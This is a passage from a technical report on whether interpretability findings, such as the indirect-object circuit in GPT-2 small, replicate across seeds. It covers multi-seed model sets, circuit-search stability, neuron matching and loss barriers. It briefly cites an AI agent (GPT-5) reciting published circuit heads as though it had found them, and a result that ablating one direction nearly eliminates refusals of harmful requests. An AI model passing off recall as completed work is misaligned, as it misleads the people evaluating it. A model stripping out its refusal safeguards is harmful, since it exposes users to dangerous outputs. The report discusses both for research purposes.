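A single similarly trained run without the feature refutes strong universality. Weak universality is compatible with almost any result unless someone lists the permitted variants in advance. Chughtai and colleagues could list them because they studied small networks trained on group composition, a task for which the mathematics gives a finite list of ways to run their algorithm. Networks trained from different seeds used different items from the list, so the researchers concluded in favor of weak universality and against strong universality. They suggest that there might still be a "periodic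 table" of features from which each network uses a selection. There is no comparable theory from which to list the possible ways to identify an indirect object.

### Whether a claim needs to replicate

Some claims don't need to hold in a second run. If a company deploys one model, an auditor wants to know how that model works, and the same model trained from a different seed is irrelevant. Chughtai and colleagues write that if universality is false, the field should shift toward automated techniques that can interpret the models of interest directly.

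*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses such a technique, applying the same automated search to the attention heads of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B on IOI and four other tasks. He et al. searched seven chat-style models of up to 7.6 billion parameters for small sets of heads that carry an answer. On fresh prompts, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims of the form "at most k heads suffice". For recalling a country's capital, the smallest sufficient set had exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and exactly three in both a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The count therefore can't be assumed to carry over from one model to another, but a new search found the right count each time.

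Trott replies that interpretability research mostly aims at general claims. He borrows two terms from psychology, "idiographic" for research that describes an individual case and "nomothetic" for research that looks for laws. He concedes that generalization would not be a concern if interpretability were idiographic. He also thinks that researchers would still need a theory under full automation, because they would have descriptions of a great many models and would need a vocabulary to say how those descriptions agree or differ. He answers the objection that most developers release only one seed by saying that this makes the question harder to study but no less important, and that open collections such as Pythia already permit some comparisons.

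Automation is a weak argument against replication, because a tool that can search any model can also search five seeds of the same one. But an AI agent asked to find a famous circuit might recall it instead of searching. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small and cites "canonical heads" from published work. Testing the agent on a retrained network, whose head numbers nobody has published, would expose such recall.

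The rung a researcher needs depends on the use:

- **Auditing one model** requires no agreement between runs. He and colleagues showed, for each of five models, that removing a single direction from the residual stream cut refusals of harmful requests from between 65 and 91% to at most 1.4%. This is informative about those five models even if retraining would produce a different direction. If the developer does retrain, the auditor has to repeat the test.
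- **Editing one model** requires the exact index in that model and evidence that changing the component has the intended effect. Reusing the edit on a retrained model requires a matched counterpart, or a new search for a component with the same role. A script that always turns down head 9.6 needs the same index.
- **Explaining a capability**, in the sense of explaining why this architecture and this data lead to it, requires at least the same algorithm in several independent runs. If the explanation mentions name-copying heads, those runs also need heads with that role.

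### Why the claim has to come first

Suppose a researcher expects name-copying heads in layers 9 and 10 of run B and finds none. She then looks for the heads that best match those in the original run, but patching them has little effect. Eventually she finds a head in layer 6 that moves some information about the names to the end of the sentence, and she reports that the mechanism has replicated.

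Her last claim was almost bound to be true. At the last token, the residual stream starts with no information about Mary or John, and only attention heads can bring it in from other tokens. If the model answers correctly, some head must have done so. He et al. replace the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with their outputs on a second sentence, in which the other name is repeated, and check whether the model switches its answer. Replacing all 144 heads must make the model respond just as it does to the second sentence. "Some set of heads carries the answer" is therefore true of every model that can do the task. The claim is informative only with a limit on the number of heads and a required success rate for the switch.

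Even then, loose claims are easier to confirm than to refute. One working example confirms that some set of at most three heads suffices. Refuting it means ruling out all 497,784 sets of one, two or three heads in GPT-2 small, so a failed search proves little unless it was exhaustive. He and colleagues tested every head individually and every pair of heads in six models of this size. In larger models, ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per case. It takes less computation to test a claim that specifies the search, such as that a given procedure with a given budget will find such a set in run B.

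Trying many candidates also inflates the best score. He and colleagues simulated the common practice of scoring every candidate set on the same batch of prompts and accepting the claim if any set passes. They used 106 or 470 candidate sets, depending on the model. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. For their own audits of the seven chat-style models, they recorded each claim, its threshold and its candidate sets before the first live test, then checked every set that passed on new prompts.

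A researcher who doesn't know which rung to expect can test all five, as long as they list them in the plan beforehand and include the ones that failed in the published results.

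## Choosing the runs and testing the method on one network

After writing down a claim, a researcher needs more training runs to test it on. Few people can afford to train a language model ten times for one experiment, but several groups have released sets of models that differ only in their seeds. Before comparing localizations across these models, the researcher should check that every model has the capability and that the localization method gives the same result when run twice on the same network.

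### Public sets of repeated runs

PolyPythias (van der Wal and colleagues) covers the most model sizes. It adds nine runs to each of five models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Every run trains for 143,000 steps on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens of English text. The collection includes checkpoints from step 0, ten points in the first 512 steps, and every thousandth step after that, so researchers can compare both when and where a head takes on its role.

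| Set | Models | Runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | Pythia at 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters | 10 per size | 154 per run |
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base | 25 | Final weights for all, 28 intermediate checkpoints for five of the runs |
| Stanford GPT-2 | GPT-2 at 124 and 355 million parameters | 5 per size | 600 per run |

In the fifty main PolyPythias runs, a new seed changes both the starting weights and the batches, so either could be the cause if a capability moves to another head. At 160 million parameters, the release also has three runs that change only the data and three that change only the starting weights. These runs can test the exchangeability argument, under which the head index should be random when the starting weights are new, but not necessarily when they are shared.

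Van der Wal and colleagues describe the other two sets only as multi-seed releases, so the extra Pythia runs are the better starting point for separating the two causes. The Stanford set, which Karamcheti and colleagues released in 2021, has the advantage that its smaller models share the architecture of GPT-2 small, the model in which Wang and colleagues found the name-copying heads. The MultiBERTs of Sellam and colleagues (2022) are based on BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, so a task that asks a model to continue a sentence would need rewriting for them.

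These models are all far smaller than frontier models. The largest multi-seed set that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters each, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 and have not released. Researchers can therefore use public runs to study replication across seeds mostly in small models.

### What a handful of seeds can show

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. One properly trained run without name-copying heads refutes the claim that every run has them. Estimating how often they occur takes far more runs. If the heads appear in all ten runs, the true rate could still be as low as 74% (a one-sided 95% bound). For five out of five runs the bound is 55%, and for 25 out of 25 it is 89%. If the heads appear in five of ten runs, the true rate could be from 19% to 81%.

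A small set of runs can easily miss a rare mechanism. If one run in ten learns a different mechanism, five runs will include no example of it 59% of the time, and ten runs will include none 35% of the time. Comparing every pair among ten runs produces 45 scores, but each run contributes to nine of them, so they carry much less information than 45 independent results.

A few runs can be enough to answer a question when chance agreement is unlikely. Suppose three runs differ only in their data, and in each run exactly one of a layer's 12 heads copies names. If that head's index were random in each run, it would be the same in all three with a probability of 1 in 144. A match would therefore be fairly good evidence that the starting weights help determine the head's position.

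Some runs also go wrong in training. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged any run whose final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average for its model size. They flagged two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, and only these two had sudden spikes in their training loss. The researchers also sorted each run's checkpoints into five states, using statistics such as the size and spread of the weights. Normal runs passed through the states in order, but seeds 3 and 4 fell back to earlier states and had left the usual path long before their accuracy suffered.

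If one of these two runs lacks a head that the other eight have, that is weaker evidence against the localization than if a normal run lacked it. But researchers have to decide whether to exclude these two runs before searching for heads. Otherwise, they could explain away any inconvenient run by finding something odd in its training history.

### Runs that lack the capability

Averages over seeds can hide runs that lack a capability. If six runs score 100% and four score 0%, their average is 60%, which describes none of them. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that on many tasks, some seeds at a given model size solve the task reliably and others fail entirely, and the share that succeed grows with size. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes this result as its starting point.

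Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same effect in the ten Pythia runs at each size. The prompt was a sequence of numbers beginning with 1 and ending with 9, followed by the same sequence without its final 9. A run counted as having the capability if its most likely next token at the end of training was 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten runs did at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

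The seed also affected when a run learned the task. In each run that learned it, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints, but the jump came at a different point each time. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues saw the same general pattern on three more tasks, including indirect object identification.

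To localize the capability, they then recorded each head's attention pattern just after the jump and inserted it into the checkpoint from just before the jump. This shows which heads' new patterns raise the probability of the right answer. No single head accounted for the jump, but inserting the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of it. In the repetition task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to copy, and the task required both.

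Their test for a capability is weak because it uses one prompt and counts a near miss as a failure. They chose single prompts because the timing shifts slightly from prompt to prompt, and they report that the findings also hold with several prompts. A replication test would be safer with many prompts and a passing score fixed in advance.

Suppose six of ten runs can do the task, and a search finds name-copying heads in five of those six. The result is five out of six for the claim that models which can do the task use such heads, but five out of ten for the claim that this architecture and data produce them. A researcher should report how many runs were capable and in how many of those the localization held.

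The failing runs are still useful as controls. If a search also finds a complete set of "name-copying heads" in a run that cannot identify indirect objects, the search criteria are probably too loose. Finding part of the mechanism there would be less surprising, because a run might have learned one of the necessary attention patterns without the others. A checkpoint from before the jump can be used as the same kind of control for a successful run.

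### How closely the runs' outputs agree

Two runs can both pass a test and still give quite different probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of this difference. It is defined as KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s)), where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to token s. Suppose run A gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and run B gives them 60% and 40%. Both rank "Mary" first, but the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical.

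The logit difference between the names is also much larger in run A, at ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 compared with ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 in run B. An ablation that lowers it by 0.4 would barely matter in run A but would eliminate the preference in run B. It therefore makes sense to express an ablation's effect as a share of each run's logit difference.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured this divergence between PolyPythias runs on 4,662 tokens of text. The runs did not steadily grow more alike:

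- For about the first 16 steps, all the models gave nearly equal probability to every token, and the divergence hardly changed.
- Until about step 256, the runs became much more similar, as they all learned how often each token occurs.
- From there to about step 2,000, they moved apart again as they began to use the context.
- After that they slowly converged, and larger models converged faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

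The models' predictions of the text improved throughout training. Runs can therefore diverge from one another even as each fits the same data better, because they make different errors. Van der Wal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in multiple-choice answers, where agreement with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to a final level of about 0.5. They suspect the peak arose because all the models first settled on the same wrong answers.

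Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement also depends on the kind of token. Seeds agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they ended further apart than they began. Agreement was high where the next token was very easy for the models to predict. A name in an IOI sentence is a noun but can also be easy to predict, so we can't tell from these results how well runs will agree on that task.

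The larger Pythia models are the better choice for a first replication test. The 14-million-parameter runs don't converge on the same outputs, so there is less reason to expect them to share internal parts. One caution about the 410-million-parameter results is that Fehlauer and colleagues used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and seed 3 at that size is one of the two runs with loss spikes.

Finding similar information in two runs also doesn't establish that they store it in the same place. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict properties such as part of speech and sentiment from each model's internal activity, and got similar results across seeds. But each classifier used a learned mixture of all the layers, so two runs could score the same even if one held the information in early layers and the other in late ones.

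### Repeating the search on a fixed network

A localization method has its own randomness, which may come from the sample of prompts or from a random starting point for the search. Repeating the search on run A alone measures the within-network variation, which is how much the result changes without any retraining.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard studied this for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), an automated method for finding circuits. An edge is a connection from one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small has thousands of edges, and patching each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effect from a gradient, which tells how fast the output changes when an activity changes slightly. If a is the activity that an edge carries and L is the task score, such as the logit difference, the estimate is

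effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a.

A gradient describes only what happens near one point, so this estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the score is L = a for values of a between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 for anything larger. Patching moves a from 2 to 0, which lowers the score from 1 to 0. At a = 2 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the clean and the corrupted input. From 2 to 0, the gradient is 0 for half the distance and 1 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. The estimated effect is then 0.5 · (0 − 2) = −1, which is the true effect. The method then ranks all edges by the size of their estimated effects and keeps enough of the top ones to connect the input to the output.

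Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied EAP-IG to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and "greater-than", in which the model completes a sentence with a year later than the one given. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 30 edges each that share 20 edges score 20/40 = 0.5.

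| What changed between searches | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| A new dataset from the same generator | 0.79 | 30% |
| The same prompts in other words | 0.80 | 15% |

Circuit error is how often the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full network. For two circuits of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their edges. More than a quarter of each circuit's edges would change even though the network stayed the same.

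Oddly, resampling the same prompts caused more variation than generating new ones. One possible reason is that resampling draws prompts with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all, which makes each sample less varied. The last row is not quite comparable with the others, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject–verb sentences.

The method's settings also mattered. On the greater-than task in the chat-tuned Llama model, two circuits had about the same error (20% and 19%) but overlapped little, with a Jaccard index of only 0.09. For indirect object identification in the same model, seven configurations found circuits of 3 to 12 edges, and each circuit gave a different answer from the full model at least 69% of the time. Because none of these circuits reproduced the model's behavior, their instability is little evidence about the real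 mechanism.

Circuits in GPT-2 small were more stable and more accurate. Their Jaccard scores fell into several clusters, which suggests that the search sometimes settles on one of a few distinct solutions. But when Méloux and colleagues corrupted the inputs with very strong random noise, the method returned circuits that were more consistent but performed poorly, so stability alone is not a sign of quality.

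### Different circuits with the same function

If two searches on one network return different circuits, one of them might be wrong, or the network may have redundant routes and each search kept a different selection of them. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from earlier in the prompt. For example, if the prompt contains A B C D and later ends with A B C, the right answer is D.

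Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one by one if patching them has little effect. They ran it on prompts made of common tokens, rare tokens and two groups of intermediate frequency, plus a mixed control, with three searches for each condition. This gave 75 circuits. Circuits for different groups of tokens contained different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger. A researcher who compared only the lists of edges might have concluded that the model copies rare tokens by a separate mechanism.

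This apparent specialization disappeared when they tested each circuit on the other groups' prompts. Edges that the search had found for only one group also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges common to most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between prompts with common and rare tokens also suggested that the circuits were not specialized. Repeated searches on the same group of tokens returned different edges that served the same function.

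Such a result is informative only if the tests can detect real differences, so the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and use a memorized pairing. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the procedure correctly found differences in both structure and function. The main experiment could still have missed very small effects, because it could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model.

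The way researchers test a circuit can hide this redundancy. A strict test keeps only the edges that the search selected. A looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. It suits claims about which heads matter, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, who kept or removed whole heads, but it can't support claims about particular edges.

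These findings fit with those of Méloux and colleagues, but they suggest a different reading of low overlap. Two circuits that share few edges may both describe the same mechanism well, provided that each reproduces the network's behavior. Many of the circuits from EAP-IG did not, so a researcher should measure how well each circuit reproduces the behavior before measuring how much the circuits overlap. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping only the edges that most repetitions select, which gives a more stable circuit to compare with run B.

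Masks over individual weights can vary even more. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (2023) describes a search for small sets of weights that a language model needs to express particular facts. Masks from three search seeds shared only about 3.7% of their combined weights. Symmetry can't explain this, because all three searches used the same model weights. The same overlap between two separately trained networks would not be evidence that training had moved the knowledge, since the search alone produces that much disagreement.

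### Splitting the weights into pieces

Neurons and heads may also be the wrong units. Parameter decomposition is a way to localize capabilities without assuming that they sit in such units. The researcher splits a network's weights into pieces that sum to the original weights, and looks for a split in which each input needs only a few pieces.

Different sets of pieces can sum to the same original weights. For example, a 2 × 2 weight matrix that copies its input (x, y) can be split into one piece that copies x and another that copies y, or into one piece for the direction (1, 1) and another for the direction (1, −1). If the inputs always have the form (x, 0) or (0, y), the first split needs only one piece per input, while the second always needs both. The first split is then the better description of how the network uses its weights.

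Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), splits each weight matrix W into a sum of pieces U_c V_cᵀ, plus a small remainder that makes the sum exact. Each piece responds to one input direction, V_c, and writes to one output direction, U_c. A second neural network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1.

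During training, the researchers turn down the supposedly unimportant pieces in many combinations, some random and some chosen by an optimizer to do as much damage as possible. The output should hardly change. They try many combinations because two pieces may cancel each other, in which case removing both does no harm but removing only one does. If the researchers only removed the two together, they would wrongly conclude that both were unimportant.

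The method had 38,912 pieces available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices and ended up using about 10,000. Each token required 205 on average. Most pieces in the attention layers spanned several heads. For example, one query piece and one key piece together directed attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. A researcher looking only at attention patterns would probably have called one of these heads, head 1 in layer 1, the previous-token head. If such a behavior is really spread over several heads, a search for a single matching head in run B could fail even though run B has the same behavior.

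The decomposition is still imperfect. Turning down random combinations of unimportant pieces raised the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.84, about the level it had reached after 27% of its training computation. The model withstood damage optimized for 20 steps but broke down completely by 160 steps.

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with new seeds for the decomposition itself. They matched each piece from one attempt to the piece in the other with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They then averaged these similarities.

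| What they compared | Two decompositions | Before training the decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Output directions (U) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input directions (V) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole pieces | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The right-hand column gives the similarity that comes from picking the best match out of many untrained pieces. Agreement was well above that level, but far from complete. The figure for whole pieces is lower partly because the measure multiplies the similarity of their U directions by that of their V directions, so two matches of 0.5 give only 0.25.

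For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders, small added networks that imitate the model's MLP layers. Transcoders trained the usual way, to reproduce each layer's output, had a similarity of 0.81 across seeds. When the researchers trained them only to preserve the model's final output, as VPD does, similarity fell to 0.44. Much of the difference between methods therefore seems to come from what they are trained to preserve. Reproducing every layer's activity gives more repeatable parts, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that some of that activity does not affect what the model does.

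The same comparison also includes a "cross-model" similarity of 0.32 for groups of pieces. Elsewhere, Bushnaq and colleagues use "cross-model" for decompositions of one language model with different numbers of available pieces. If the term means the same here, the figure is another measure of variation within one network, rather than evidence that two separately trained language models contain similar pieces.

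The number of pieces was much more stable than their identity. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces whether the researchers made half as many available as in the main experiment or four times as many. They take this as a sign that the method does not produce ever narrower pieces when more are available.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they are unsure how much weight to give these similarities. Neural networks have many equally good solutions, and they think a trained network may also have many equally faithful decompositions. On this view, agreement across seeds is desirable but matters less than whether each decomposition correctly describes what the network does.

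That may be enough for work on a single model, but it makes replication harder to test. If a piece of run A has no close match in a second decomposition of run A, there is little reason to expect one in run B. One could instead compare what the pieces do by removing one from each decomposition and checking whether the same predictions change. If they do, the two pieces may represent the same part of the mechanism even though their weights differ.

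## Matching the parts of two networks

To find out whether run B has counterparts of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, a researcher needs a matching, which pairs each component of one network with a component of the other. The basic method is to run both networks on the same inputs, measure the similarity of every possible pair of components, and choose the matching with the highest total similarity.

### From recorded activity to pairs

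To compare the neurons in one layer, the researcher feeds the same text to both runs and records each neuron's output at every token. This gives one list of numbers per neuron, and the lists are comparable because the 500th number refers to the same token in both runs. The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two neurons' outputs rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores the overall size of the outputs, so a neuron in run B whose output is always twice that of a neuron in run A still counts as a perfect match.

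Suppose each run has three neurons, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Taking the best available pair at each step can miss the matching with the highest total. Here, it pairs A1 with B1 (0.90), then A3 with B3 (0.40), which leaves A2 with B2 (0.30), for a total of 1.60. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 instead gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05, because A1's score falls by 0.10 while A2's rises by 0.55.

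Finding the pairing with the best total is called the assignment problem. Three neurons allow only six pairings, but an MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and far too many pairings to list. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without listing them all. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) explains why this is feasible by comparing the neurons to warehouses. Each neuron in run A holds one unit of goods, each neuron in run B needs one unit, and shipping costs more between neurons that respond differently. Allowing split shipments makes the problem much easier to solve, and unless several plans tie for cheapest, the cheapest plan still sends each unit whole to one destination.

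A one-to-one assignment pairs every neuron, even those with no real counterpart. A correlation of 0.40 means that B3 accounts for only 16% of the variation in A3, so it may be better to leave A3 unmatched. A researcher can allow for this by setting a minimum similarity before looking at the pairs. If A3 carries the capability, the right conclusion is that the matching found no counterpart, since testing B3 would provide little evidence about replication.

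Some researchers drop the one-to-one requirement and match each neuron to the most similar neuron in the other network. In the example, A1 and A2 would both match B1, and the average correlation would be 0.72. If the matching starts from run B instead, B1 and B2 both match A1, and the average is 0.70. So the score depends on which network the matching starts from. Khosla and Williams point out that this method makes a layer with many neurons look similar to everything. In their example, two three-neuron networks score 0 against each other, but each scores a perfect 1 against the same six-neuron network.

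### Activity, weights or attention patterns

The method described so far, activation matching, assumes that components with the same activity do the same job. This assumption can fail if the sample lacks the inputs on which their activity differs, as with the fur and dog-body detectors.

Weight matching uses no text. It pairs neurons that have similar incoming and outgoing weights, on the assumption that they compute similar things. The best-known version is part of Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa introduced in 2022. However, Theus and colleagues note that Git Re-Basin's activation and weight matching closely resemble a method that Sidak Pal Singh and Jaggi published in 2020.

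One difficulty is that the layers depend on one another. A neuron's incoming weights are listed in the order of the previous layer's neurons, so comparing them across runs requires a matching of the previous layer. Its outgoing weights require a matching of the next layer. The aim is therefore to choose a reordering P_ℓ for every hidden layer ℓ of run B that minimizes

Σ_ℓ ‖W_ℓ^A − P_ℓ W_ℓ^B P_{ℓ−1}ᵀ‖²,

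the total squared difference between the two sets of weights. No efficient exact method is known. Git Re-Basin holds all layers but one fixed, solves that layer as an assignment problem, and then moves on to another layer in random order.

Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, explain that an early mistake can spread because each step fixes definite pairs and the next step builds on them. The result can also depend on the order of the layers. Their own method, which they developed for networks that store 3D scenes, works from input to output and makes the pairs definite gradually.

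A researcher can test a matching program by shuffling the neurons of run A and matching the shuffled network to the original, since the correct matching is known. According to Horioka and colleagues, most existing methods pass this kind of test, but independently trained networks are much harder to match because the similarities are noisier. For those networks, it would make sense to repeat the matching with several layer orders and trust only the pairs that recur.

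In a transformer, the residual stream may also be rotated between runs, so Theus and colleagues first estimate one rotation for the whole stream and apply it. They then compare heads by their query–key products (QK) and value–output products (OV), measuring the mismatch between head i and head j as ‖QK_i − QK_j‖² + ‖OV_i − OV_j‖². A poor estimate of the rotation makes all these comparisons less reliable.

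Comparing attention patterns avoids this problem, because their entries refer to tokens and so mean the same thing in both runs. A researcher can record the patterns of all heads on the same text, correlate them and solve the assignment problem as before. But heads with identical patterns could still do different things. For example, one could raise the logit of the name it attends to while another lowers it. If many heads attend almost entirely to the first token in ordinary text, the method will also struggle to distinguish them. It would help to also compare which output words each head makes more likely.

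Researchers can also compare whole layers instead of single components. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) describes two such methods. One finds the rotation that best aligns two layers, and the other predicts one layer's activity using any linear combination of the second layer's activity. These comparisons find agreement more easily, but they don't match individual components across runs. Suppose two neurons in run A output x and y, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and two neurons in run B output (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. A rotation aligns the layers perfectly, while the best one-to-one pairs have a correlation of only 0.71. Both runs contain the same information, but a localization to a single neuron in run A has no exact single-neuron equivalent in run B.

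### Split components, dead units and other layers

One-to-one matching can mislead when one component does a job in run A but two heads with the same attention pattern share it in run B. Suppose run A has one name-copying head and run B has two that each do half the work. The method pairs run A's head with only one of them, and patching that one has about half the expected effect. The researcher might then report a weak replication even though the whole mechanism is present in run B. To avoid this, the researcher can check whether other heads are nearly as similar to run A's head before testing the counterpart, and if so patch them together.

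Optimal transport, the mathematics behind the warehouse comparison, is one way to permit such matches. In the soft matching of Khosla and Williams, each of the N neurons in a layer holds a 1/N share that it can divide among several partners, so the method can compare layers of different sizes. But two runs of the same architecture have layers of equal size, and the best plan is then one-to-one again, so this method won't reveal a split. A variant that rewards spreading the shares allows many-to-one matches between layers of equal size. Theus and colleagues found that such soft matches can improve merged networks, although the transformed run B then computes only approximately the same function as before.

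Equal shares can also lower the score artificially. Suppose run A has a curve detector and an unrelated edge detector, and run B has two identical curve detectors and one edge detector. Run A's curve detector has a share of 1/2, but run B's two curve detectors have a combined share of 2/3, so the remaining 1/6 has to be matched with run A's edge detector. The score is 5/6, even though every neuron has a perfect counterpart.

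A dead neuron, whose output never changes, has an undefined correlation with every other neuron because the formula divides by zero. Weight matching still pairs it with another neuron, based on weights that have no effect. It is best to leave dead neurons out of the matching and list them separately, after checking on plenty of text that they don't just respond to something rare.

In mixture-of-experts models, each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and usually sends each token to only a few of them. The order of the experts is as arbitrary as that of heads, and Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, developed a method for matching experts. They note that how an expert would process inputs it never receives has no effect on the model. An activation matching should therefore compare experts only on tokens that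 the model sends to them.

Most of these methods also match layer 9 only with layer 9, so they will miss the counterpart of a layer 9 component that copies names if run B does this in layer 8. For heads, a simple solution is to put all 144 heads of each run in one table. For neurons, *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a method that matches neurons while estimating how strongly each layer of one network corresponds to each layer of the other. A matching across layers can locate counterparts, but it is not a symmetry, so using it to rearrange run B's weights would change the function the network computes.

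### The loss barrier

If a matching does use only symmetries, the rearranged run B works exactly as before. Researchers often judge such a matching by mixing the weights of the two runs and measuring how well the mixture performs. Let θ_A and θ_B be the full sets of weights and L the loss on test data. The loss barrier is

B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ].

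The barrier measures how far the loss rises above the level expected from the two endpoints. Many experiments measure it only at the midpoint, λ = 1/2. When the barrier is about zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity.

The two-neuron networks from earlier in the report show how matching lowers the barrier. Network A has neurons (2, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 3), and network B has (6, −6, 0.5) and (4, 0, 0.5), where the numbers are the input weight, bias and output weight. Both networks output 2 when x = 1. Averaging their weights directly gives a network with neurons (4, −3, 0.75) and (2.5, −0.5, 1.75), which outputs 4.25. If we swap B's neurons before averaging, the average network outputs 2.25. If we also undo the rescaling, the two networks have identical weights and their average outputs 2.

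Theus and colleagues tested whether undoing more of a transformer's symmetries would lower the barrier in the same way. They trained small vision transformers on the image-classification datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with four seeds. They also trained two six-layer GPT-2-style language models on a collection of books. Besides activation and weight matching, they used a learned matching, which starts from the weight matching and adjusts the neuron order, the head order and the rotation of the residual stream to reduce the mixed network's loss.

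| Loss barrier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The vision transformers reached a barrier of zero, but the language models did not. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a barrier of 0.41 means that the mixed network gives the right token about two-thirds as much probability as the original runs do, on a geometric average. Without matching, the mixed network gives it about 1% as much.

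The most informative result for localization comes from Theus and colleagues, who found that learned matching kept essentially the same pairs of heads and neurons as weight matching. The language models' barrier still fell from 1.57 to 0.41, and nearly all the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. The size of the barrier is therefore a poor guide to how good the pairs are.

### Can a barrier vanish without matching locations?

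A zero barrier does not show that each capability sits in the same place in both networks. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample. The researchers trained image classifiers 16 or 32 times as wide as usual and averaged the weights of independent runs without matching them. For the two convolutional networks they tested on CIFAR-10, the averaged network was only 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. Weight matching increased the losses to 7.0 and 5.1 points, although the figures varied a lot between pairs. The averaged networks remained accurate even when the researchers randomly shuffled the neurons first.

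Pairing neurons at random can't match them with their counterparts, so averaging must work for another reason. Ito and colleagues found that most neurons in these wide networks were nearly inactive, and that the active ones in different runs overlapped less as width increased. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and network A uses only neurons 1 and 2 while network B uses only 3 and 4. The averaged network contains both sets. Averaging halves every weight, so with one layer of weights before the neurons and one after, the network outputs (f_A + f_B)/4, where f_A and f_B are the original outputs. If A and B agree, this is half the original output, so the highest-scoring answer stays the same. The merged network is then as accurate as the originals, even though every active neuron in A was paired with an inactive one in B.

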